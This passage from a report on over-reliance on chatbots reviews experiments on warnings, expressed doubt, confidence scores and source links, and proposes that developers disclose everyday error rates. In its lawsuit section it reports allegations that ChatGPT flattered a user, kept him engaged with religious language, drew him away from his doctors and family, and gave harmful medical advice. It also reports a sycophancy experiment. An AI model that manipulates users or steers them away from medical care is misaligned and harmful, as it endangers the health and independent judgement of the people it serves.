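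Those figures give some support to the view that people rely on chatbots too little. If q is the share of puzzles the chatbot gets right, having it improves the average score when

25q > 15(1 − q)

or when q is above 37.5%. A chatbot that was right 90% of the time would raise the average by about 21 points, even though its users would still fall for many of its mistakes. But a rise in the average is little comfort to someone who gets a wrong drug dose. The puzzles also differ from everyday facts, because a careful person can find the error by thinking, which doesn't work for a deadline.

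A study of medical advice shows that an AI's answers can persuade people without help from the AI's reputation. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar and colleagues asked 300 people to judge doctors' and AI-written replies to medical questions. Physicians had rated the AI replies as high or low in accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell the AI's replies from the doctors'. They found even the inaccurate AI replies about as trustworthy as the doctors' replies, and many said they would follow them.

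If people can't tell that a reply comes from an AI, claims about AI can't be the reason they believe it. In ordinary use, though, people know they are talking to a chatbot, so its reputation could make them more trusting of the reply or more wary. The participants also only said what they would do, and with a real illness, some would probably have asked someone else first.

### Convenience, length and tone

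The convenience of chatbots is partly an illusion, at least for simple tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist and saying what colour white and black make. People could do each task alone or use a chatbot, and they used the chatbot 47% of the time. A separate group, asked which they would prefer, chose the chatbot 33% of the time. On the easiest tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%.

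People expected the chatbot to save them 56 seconds per task on average. It saved about 8 seconds, which is small enough to be due to chance. On the easier tasks it slowed them down by 10 seconds, because typing or pasting the question took longer than answering it themselves. Using the chatbot also made people more likely to use it again. Those whom the researchers had told to use it for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started out working alone.

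These results make habit a plausible alternative to advertising as an explanation for reliance. They also suggest that surveys may understate how often people use AI, since many don't seem to notice how readily they turn to it for small things. But the experiments measured whether people used a chatbot, not whether they accepted wrong answers. Looking up a deadline also takes longer than adding 27 and 56, so using a chatbot for that may save time.

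Marketing may also contribute to the belief that AI is convenient. Participants believed that AI in particular makes work faster. They expected help from another person to save them only about 11 seconds. Companies advertise AI's speed as well as its expertise, but Yu and colleagues didn't ask participants where their belief came from.

The length of an answer can also affect how much people believe it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, published in 2025, Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations. People generally overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. A chatbot that adds three paragraphs about voter registration to a wrong date could therefore seem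 more reliable than one that gives only the wrong date.

The evidence on warmth is weaker than it first looks. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half the participants used a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer of more help. Its answers contained the same facts as the neutral version's. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. A participant with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would therefore have about a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one.

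Warmth raised agreement with right answers almost as much as with wrong ones, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues emphasize the effect on wrong answers, but the two estimates are too similar to show that warmth affects them more. It may simply make people more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether or not it is right. Warmth also had no clear effect on how many questions people got right or on whether they checked the answers. The neutral chatbot scored 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7, so a comparison with a cold chatbot might have shown a larger effect.

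In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, the wording of a chatbot's answer did little to predict what the user would do next. Users were slightly more likely to ask for evidence when an answer expressed uncertainty, but features such as hedges, disclaimers and links predicted their replies only a little better than guessing. The topic of the conversation predicted replies slightly better than those features did. This fits the finding that checking depends mostly on the person. Tone could still affect belief, since people tend to believe a confident speaker and users who doubt an answer may not say so.

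### Telling these causes apart from marketing

In March 2026, 76% of US adults said they could trust information generated by AI only some of the time or hardly ever, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That share was largely unchanged from the university's April 2025 poll, although OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in between, promising a "PhD-level expert". If companies' claims were a major cause of trust, trust should have risen after such a big launch.

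In the same period, the share of US adults who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). If more people use AI while trust in it stays flat, growing trust is unlikely to explain the increase. This is some of the best survey evidence for the view that convenience affects use more than claims of expert-level AI do.

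This evidence is still far from conclusive, because the launch may not have reached many people who weren't already paying attention. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025, but was still 48% in February 2026. In the two Quinnipiac polls, the share who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI went from 47% to 45%. Bad news about AI could also have cancelled out the effect of the launch. The phrase "information generated by AI" covers fake photographs as well as answers about tax, so someone could trust ChatGPT more and still give the same reply.

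Ordinary polls are also too small to detect a modest effect. Suppose a third of adults hear a claim, and it persuades 5% of them to start trusting AI most of the time. The share of all adults with that level of trust would rise by 1.7 percentage points. Two polls would need about 10,000 people each for an 80% chance of detecting that rise, about twice as many as in the largest surveys described here.

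Comparing people who have heard claims of expert-level AI with people who haven't wouldn't isolate the effect of the claims, because the two groups differ in other ways. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. Excited people probably also read more about AI launches, so a survey would find that people who had heard the claims relied on chatbots more, even if the claims had no effect.

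Following the same people over time would reduce this problem. Researchers could ask a panel about trust and checking shortly before a launch, then repeat the questions a month later and ask who had heard the claim of expert-level ability. If trust rose only among people who had heard the claim, and had not been rising faster among them beforehand, the claim would be a likely cause. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* explains that researchers at Rutgers and Northeastern surveyed Americans on AI three times between October 2024 and August 2026. But the researchers recruited people online with quotas instead of choosing them at random, which makes small changes between surveys hard to interpret.

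The test of real capability claims proposed earlier could separate the causes more cleanly if it also varied the answers and how easy they are to check. Half the participants would read a research announcement first, half would see long answers instead of short ones, half would see warm answers instead of neutral ones, and half would have the official page one click away instead of several, in every combination. Because every participant contributes to all four comparisons, the researchers could measure each effect without recruiting four times as many people. They would need about four times as many to find out whether the causes strengthen one another, for example whether an announcement matters more when the answer is long, assuming that extra effect is as large as the individual effects.

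| Possible cause | What would show that it matters |
|---|---|
| Marketing | People accept more wrong answers after reading the announcement, although the answers are the same |
| Convenience | People check more when the official page is one click away |
| Length | People accept more wrong answers when the explanation is longer |
| Warmth | People accept more wrong answers when the tone is friendlier |

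Chatbot companies could run the most realistic version of this experiment. A company could show an announcement to a random half of its users and then count how often each half opened the official page after asking about a deadline or a dose. With millions of users, it could detect a one-point difference, and participants would be asking questions whose answers they needed. The company would still miss anyone who checked in another app or asked a pharmacist, so it would also have to survey some users.

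## What warnings achieve and what developers should disclose

Chatbots already carry warnings, such as ChatGPT's notice in January 2026, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Experiments suggest that a general notice like this hardly changes how much people trust the answers. Expressing doubt in the answer itself seems to work better, at least in one careful experiment. No warning tested so far removes the need for developers to disclose how often their products get everyday questions wrong.

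### General warnings

Researchers in Germany tested a general warning in a preregistered experiment. In October 2023, 508 adults read a conversation in which a fictitious chatbot, ChatAI, answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first read a notice that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its answers might suffer. Those who saw the notice rated the chatbot about as trustworthy, and its information about as credible, as those who did not. They rated it slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

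More than half the participants failed a check on what they had read about the data sources. Excluding them didn't change the result, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. Participants' ratings were far more closely related to their general attitude to chatbots than to the notice. Because everything ChatAI told them was correct, the experiment doesn't show whether a warning helps people catch an error.

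Making a warning more prominent may not help much either. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short advisory texts with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or nowhere, and asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.26 out of 5 for a banner at the top and 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer. Because people gave middling ratings even when there was no disclaimer, the question was a poor measure of influence. The title's claim that disclaimers create overconfidence is also much stronger than the evidence for it, which is mainly participants' comments. One participant, for example, thought the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.

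*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested more specific wording in a larger experiment. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference. A banner warning that it might agree with users "even when you are wrong" slightly lowered participants' trust in the chatbot and their ratings of its objectivity. This warning did not make them noticeably less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologize or make amends.

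A warning might work better against factual errors than against flattery, because people want to believe they were in the right but have no such attachment to the date of a deadline. Even so, a company that measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that this banner worked.

### Doubt expressed in the answer

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Most saw answers from a fictitious AI search engine, which were based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of these answers were wrong. For some participants, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, the doubt was impersonal, as in "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

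| What people saw | Final answers that matched the AI's | Final answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with "There is uncertainty" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person wording lowered agreement and raised accuracy. With the impersonal wording, agreement was also lower and accuracy higher, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

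The table also allows a rough estimate of over-reliance and under-reliance. Let A be the share of final answers that match the AI's and C the share that are correct. Because the AI was right exactly half the time, people accepted

right answers: A + C − 50%
wrong answers: A − C + 50%

People accepted about 95% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones when the answers expressed no doubt. When the answers included "I'm not sure", people accepted about 98% of the right ones and 52% of the wrong ones. These estimates are rough because the published averages come from a statistical model, but Kim and colleagues' exploratory analysis also traced the gain to people accepting fewer wrong answers. In this experiment, the expressed doubt made people more careful without making them reject more right answers.

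That is surprising, because the researchers attached the doubt to right and wrong answers alike, so it gave no clue to which were which. It may have reminded people that the AI could be wrong. If so, a chatbot that hedged mainly when it was wrong should do better still. A chatbot that hedged every answer might do worse, if people came to ignore the phrase as they seem to ignore general notices.

People who saw no AI answers mostly searched the web, and they did as well as anyone, and faster. But the AI was wrong half the time, so this doesn't mean that people would be better off without a current chatbot. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would have scored about 89% when it expressed no doubt and 93% when it did, compared with 74% on their own.

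Microsoft's design guidance cites this experiment in recommending that chatbots express doubt in the first person. But it warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them on their actual users. Showing doubt in too much detail, for example, can increase reliance. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marked on individual words agreed with the AI more and were surer of their own answers than people who saw it marked on larger units of meaning. Perhaps those who saw individual words marked assumed the unmarked words were reliable.

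### Confidence scores

People disagree about what a confidence percentage means, though it looks more informative than a phrase. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about how an AI might display its confidence. Some thought 85% was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One said, "So I wouldn't need to do that," because they took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked.

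The researchers then showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics exercise or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or icons for sources, and others had none of these. The indicators only slightly changed how accurate people thought the answer was and how much they trusted it. Those differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

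Participants also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63. One wrong answer gave a starting dose of the drug that was five times too high. Another told people to water a snake plant every day, which many gardeners would know can kill it. The right and wrong answers about the dose both ended with advice to consult a health professional, so that advice didn't help participants tell them apart.

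Showing people a model's confidence score can make them more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. With the answer alone, their accuracy rose by 6 percentage points and their confidence by 11. When they also saw the model's confidence, their accuracy rose by 7.5 points and their confidence by 16, leaving them about 85% confident and 70% correct.

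Confidence scores do the most harm when they don't match the AI's accuracy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| The AI's average stated confidence | Gain in people's accuracy from its advice |
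|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points |

Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers told a new group of 126 people whether the AI's confidence scores were too high, too low or about right, and showed them the results of practice rounds. In this group, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognized the problem, and they followed less of its wrong advice. But they also rejected more of its right advice, so their overall results did not improve significantly. They concluded that the AI was bad at recognizing cities, but inflated scores alone don't show that.

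The experiment did not involve a conversation with a chatbot, and errors had no consequences outside it. Even so, the result suggests a danger in correcting inflated capability claims. People who learn that a company exaggerated may trust the product's good answers less, as well as its bad ones.

### Links to an official source

A link to the official page avoids some of these problems because the user doesn't have to judge how confident the AI is, but few people follow such links. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw answers without expressed doubt said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about three-quarters of their answers. Click-tracking software recorded an estimated 3%. That estimate is uncertain because individuals varied a great deal, but the gap is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people report how often they check.

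Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, describe another experiment in which answers with sources led to less over-reliance, although participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suggest that the names of reputable sources may have helped more than the sources' contents. That would be worrying for everyday facts, because a chatbot can cite a reputable source for outdated information, such as last year's deadline.

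In their own experiment, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's judgement of a claim or do more research. Participants could click to open two source texts on the same screen as the AI's verdict, and they most often named these texts as the most useful information they had. Everyone had access to the texts, so the experiment can't show how much they reduced mistakes, but it does suggest that showing the source text is better than giving a row of links. A chatbot that gives a registration deadline could show the sentence from the state's election site that contains the date, and say when the page last changed.

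None of these experiments tested a warning about a particular kind of question, such as a notice that the chatbot often gives outdated voting rules. Such warnings might work better than general ones, as specific warnings have in research on misinformation.

| Approach | Example | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | "ChatGPT can make mistakes" | Little or no effect on trust | It is the same for every answer |
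| Warning about a kind of question | "Voting rules may be out of date" | No direct test for everyday facts | The developer must know the weak spots |
| Doubt in one answer | "I'm not sure, but it seems" | Fewer wrong answers accepted | The model must recognize its own likely errors |
| Official source | The state's election page | Less over-reliance in one experiment | Few people open links |

### When people reject right answers

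Warren, Eser and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Whether such a warning helps overall depends on what people do after rejecting an answer.

Suppose a chatbot gets 14 of every 100 answers wrong, and a warning lowers the share of wrong answers people accept from 80% to 65% and the share of right answers from 95% to 90%. Per 100 answers, people would then accept 2.1 fewer wrong ones and reject 4.3 more right ones.

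If they respond to doubt by opening the official page, the warning causes 6.4 extra checks, which cost about $13 at $2 each. If each wrong answer leads to a $300 penalty, the warning saves $630. It would still be worthwhile if each mistake cost only $7.

The result changes if people respond to doubt by giving up. If the right answers tell people that they qualify for a $600 tax credit, and anyone who rejects such an answer doesn't apply, the warning costs $2,580 in unclaimed credits, far more than the $630 it saves. A warning on an everyday high-stakes question should therefore tell the user where to check the answer, for example by adding "check the limit on this page" to "This may be wrong."

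The numbers also depend on the chatbot's accuracy. If it got only 2 answers in 100 wrong, the same warning would prevent 0.3 mistakes per 100 answers and cause people to reject 4.9 right ones. As chatbots improve, warnings on every answer become harder to justify, and it becomes more useful to warn people about the kinds of questions chatbots still often get wrong.

### What developers disclose now

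Developers publish much of their testing in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its abilities and risks. These sometimes include useful figures on factual errors. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 11.6% of the fast model's answers and 4.8% of the reasoning model's answers contained at least one major factual error. Both models had web access, and the prompts were representative of real ChatGPT use.

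That is closer to what an ordinary user needs than any score in research mathematics. It also reports the fast model separately. But the prompts covered everything people ask ChatGPT, so performance on tax limits could be much worse than the average. OpenAI also used another AI to find the errors, and human reviewers agreed with its judgements of individual claims only about 75% of the time.

The figures on everyday questions that developers published in 2026 are harder to use. OpenAI reported a 71% fall in flagged health responses but did not give the starting rate. Anthropic's 95% figure is the share of election questions for which its model searched the web, not the share it answered correctly.

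Hardly any of this reaches someone who opens the app to ask a question. They may see the general notice, but the error rates are in a document on another website. Publishing them there still has some value, because a journalist or an election official can find them and make them more widely known. But a company that puts an expert score in a headline and an everyday error rate deep in a system card has told the public only the expert score.

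Warnings inside the answers have also become rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 health questions to successive generations of language models and found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. This may have done less harm than it appears to, because general warnings achieve little. "I am not a doctor", for example, doesn't help anyone find a wrong dose. But the disclaimers appeared where people were reading, and a developer that removes them could replace them with something more specific.

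### Testable claims and permitted exaggeration

Consumer law in the US, the EU and the UK requires companies to have evidence for claims that someone could test. It generally allows exaggerations that nobody would take literally, often called puffery.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them. In 2025 it applied this standard in a case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool had been built for academic writing and was right only 53% of the time on general text. The company settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence.

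The Workado case resembles the problem with capability claims because it concerns a product that may work well on one kind of material but is advertised for all kinds. In an earlier case, DoNotPay had called its chatbot "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company never tested whether the chatbot performed like a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

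A true claim can still break consumer protection rules. Under the FTC's policy on deception, a company is responsible for a misleading meaning that reasonable consumers take from its words, even if another meaning is true. Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also covers factually correct information if its presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and it affects what they decide to buy or use.

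So a regulator could in principle object to an accurate physics score if it led people to expect accurate tax answers. The regulator would need evidence that ordinary consumers draw that conclusion and that it affects their decisions. The experiments on human projection provide good evidence that people generalize within mathematics, but much less that they generalize from physics to deadlines. A case against a narrow claim, such as a score of 49 out of 50 on physics calculations, would therefore probably be weak.

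UK advertising rules similarly require advertisers to hold documentary evidence for claims that consumers are likely to regard as objective, but permit obvious exaggeration that doesn't materially mislead. The rules generally don't cover press releases or remarks to journalists, where some of the boldest AI claims appear. Consumer law is broader, and since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking it.

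The claims described earlier fall at different points along this line. GPT-5.2 Thinking's 70.9% result against specialists is clearly testable. "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you" is also testable, though it sounds like an exaggeration. Altman's remark that GPT-5 "really feels like" a PhD-level expert is the hardest to place, because "feels like" makes it an opinion while "PhD-level" suggests a measurement.

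The EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to show the public an error rate for everyday questions. It requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, but this kind of basic disclosure had no detectable effect in Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues' experiment. The Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but a general chatbot answering a question about a tax limit would not normally be classed as high-risk. Developers of general-purpose models must also document their evaluations for regulators and for companies that build on the models.

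### The Winters lawsuit

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on July 22, 2026, may test some of these questions. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice nearly killed him. According to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report, he alleges that GPT-4o advised him in 2025 to limit his movement and stay at home when he had recurrent dizzy spells. He also alleges that the chatbot told him the tenderness in his groin was probably not dangerous.

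The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs caused by blood clots. The suit says doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused it. It also alleges that the chatbot at first advised him to consult a medical professional, later dropped these disclaimers, and even after his hospital stay urged him to avoid the rehabilitation his doctors had recommended.

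OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never be a substitute for medical care. He said that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger challenge and could make it harder for people to use helpful tools. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

Winters' lawyers connect the harm to marketing. One of them, Tiffany Brown, says in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that OpenAI markets itself extensively as an advanced tool, including for people seeking medical information, without rigorous safety testing. The suit makes eight claims, including negligence and violations of California consumer protection law. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Winters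 also argues ChatGPT went beyond giving information and practised medicine without a licence.

Even if all true, these allegations don't show that capability claims caused Winters to rely on ChatGPT. The suit also alleges other causes, including that the chatbot flattered him, used religious language to keep him engaged and drew him away from his family and doctors over several months. That is very different from looking up a dose once. To connect the harm to advertising, his lawyers would have to show which claims he had seen or heard and how they affected him.

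OpenAI says nobody should use ChatGPT in place of a doctor, but Winters alleges in his lawsuit that it stopped reminding him of this when he needed it. If so, a caveat on a launch page would have been of little use to him. He wants the court to order OpenAI to make the chatbot end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help, and to pause the rollout of its health product until outside auditors examine its safety. OpenAI opened that product to all US adults the day after he sued.

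Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another case, one closer to an everyday high-stakes question. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. A pharmacist or doctor could have checked such a schedule quickly.

### Proposals for better disclosure

The most direct proposal is for developers to publish an error rate for everyday high-stakes questions whenever they announce an expert-level result. An announcement that an AI solved 49 of 50 physics problems would also include how often the company's chatbot gets a deadline or a dose wrong. This would give readers a figure they might otherwise guess, without anyone having to prove that the physics claim is misleading.

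Disclosing an error rate may do little to reduce reliance. In the speed dating experiment, even a stated accuracy of 60% didn't make people follow the model less. Someone who reads that a chatbot is right 86% of the time may feel reassured. The experiment on expert claims proposed earlier could test this by adding a group that reads the claim together with an error rate. If that group accepted as many wrong answers as people who read the claim alone, the disclosure would have failed as a message to users.

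Error rates could still be worth publishing even if the average user never reads them. Election officials could see which rules chatbots get wrong and rewrite their web pages. Journalists could compare products, and developers would have a reason to bring their error rates down.

A second proposal is to report the figure for the default free model, since most people use that one. Developers can easily report the figure for their best model too, as they could object that the free model's figure alone hides their best work and that paying users deserve to know what they are getting. The GPT-5 figures covered roughly both, which made them more useful.

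Third, developers could name the kinds of question on which a model is weak. This is probably the best of the proposals for ordinary users, because they can learn which answers to check from a warning such as "often gives outdated rules for absentee ballots", but not from an overall error rate. However, any list will be incomplete, and users may take everything not on it as safe, much as readers may have done with unmarked words. Developers should therefore also state which subjects they have tested.

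The last proposal is independent testing. Full Fact, which publishes the questions and model answers behind its own tests, argues that AI companies "should not be marking their own homework". It notes that the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC there was now broad agreement that companies should submit to independent auditors. But he was talking about safety in general, and it is easier for companies to agree to an audit of dangerous capabilities than to public scores for their chatbots' answers to tax questions.

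Anthropic and Google have objected that outside tests used the developer interface or asked rare questions. Both objections are fair, and the companies could fix these problems most easily. They could give testers access to the consumer product and a random sample of the questions people ask, with personal details removed.

Another objection is that the figures depend on what counts as an error, as the election tests showed, so a company could choose a flattering definition. Companies should therefore publish the definition and the questions, and count errors that could harm someone separately. But developers could train their models on the published questions, so testers could release only half of them and check whether the model does suspiciously better on those than on the secret half.

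Developers can still publish a figure even though models change quickly. A result from November may not describe the product in January, so they would need to date the figure and repeat the test. If checking one answer against official sources takes ten minutes, checking 200 takes about 33 hours, which is manageable for a company that can run dozens of benchmarks for a launch.

Pusateri's worry about putting people off useful tools is more serious. An error rate of 14% looks bad on its own, so the developer should also publish a human baseline, such as how often people using a search engine get the same questions wrong. If the chatbot does better, the disclosure will help the company.

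Competition is probably the biggest obstacle to publishing error rates. The first company to admit that its chatbot gets 14% of everyday questions wrong will look worse than a rival that publishes nothing, even if the rival's figure is 25%. A shared test, run by an outside body and applied to every large chatbot at once, would remove that disadvantage. Regulators could require such a test, though they would have to update the questions as rules change.

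### A sample disclosure

Suppose a developer takes a random sample of 200 questions that users have asked about US voting rules, tax limits, medicine doses and refund rights, 50 of each. Independent checkers compare the free model's answers with official sources and find 28 wrong. The error rate is 28/200, or 14%. For an error rate p measured on n questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately

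1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86/200) = 0.048

or about 5 percentage points. The rate for all such questions is therefore probably between 9% and 19%. The developer could publish this:

> In November 2026, independent checkers asked our free chatbot 200 questions about US voting rules, tax limits, medicine doses and refund rights, with web search turned on. It got 28 wrong (14%, give or take 5 points). Twelve of those mistakes could have lost someone money, harmed their health or deprived them of a legal right. Mistakes were more common on tax limits than on medicine doses. We recommend checking any date, limit or dose on the official page.

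The breakdown by subject would be much less precise. With invented results, it might look like this, using a method of calculating the range that suits small samples:

| Kind of question | Wrong answers, of 50 | Error rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax limits | 11 | 22% | 13–35% |
| Voting rules | 9 | 18% | 10–31% |
| Refund rights | 5 | 10% | 4–21% |
| Medicine doses | 3 | 6% | 2–16% |

Only the gap in error rates between tax limits and medicine doses is too large to attribute easily to chance, so the developer couldn't honestly say that the model is worse on tax than on voting. It would also be wrong to conclude that doses are safe to leave unchecked, because their true error rate could be as high as 16% and a wrong dose can do far more harm than a missed refund.

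The overall margin of error matters less for deciding whether to check an answer than for comparing products. If opening the official page takes $2 worth of a user's time, checking is worthwhile at a 14% error rate whenever a mistake would cost more than about $14. The threshold is $22 at a 9% error rate and about $11 at 19%, so a $300 penalty easily justifies checking at any of these rates. For comparing products, 200 questions are too few. If a rival got 10% wrong on a separate sample of the same size, the difference could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 4,600 questions.

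Few users would read even this short notice, so the developer should also show the relevant part of it in the chat. Under an answer about an income limit, users could see that the chatbot got about one in five tax limits wrong in its last test, along with the sentence from the tax authority's page that gives the current figure.
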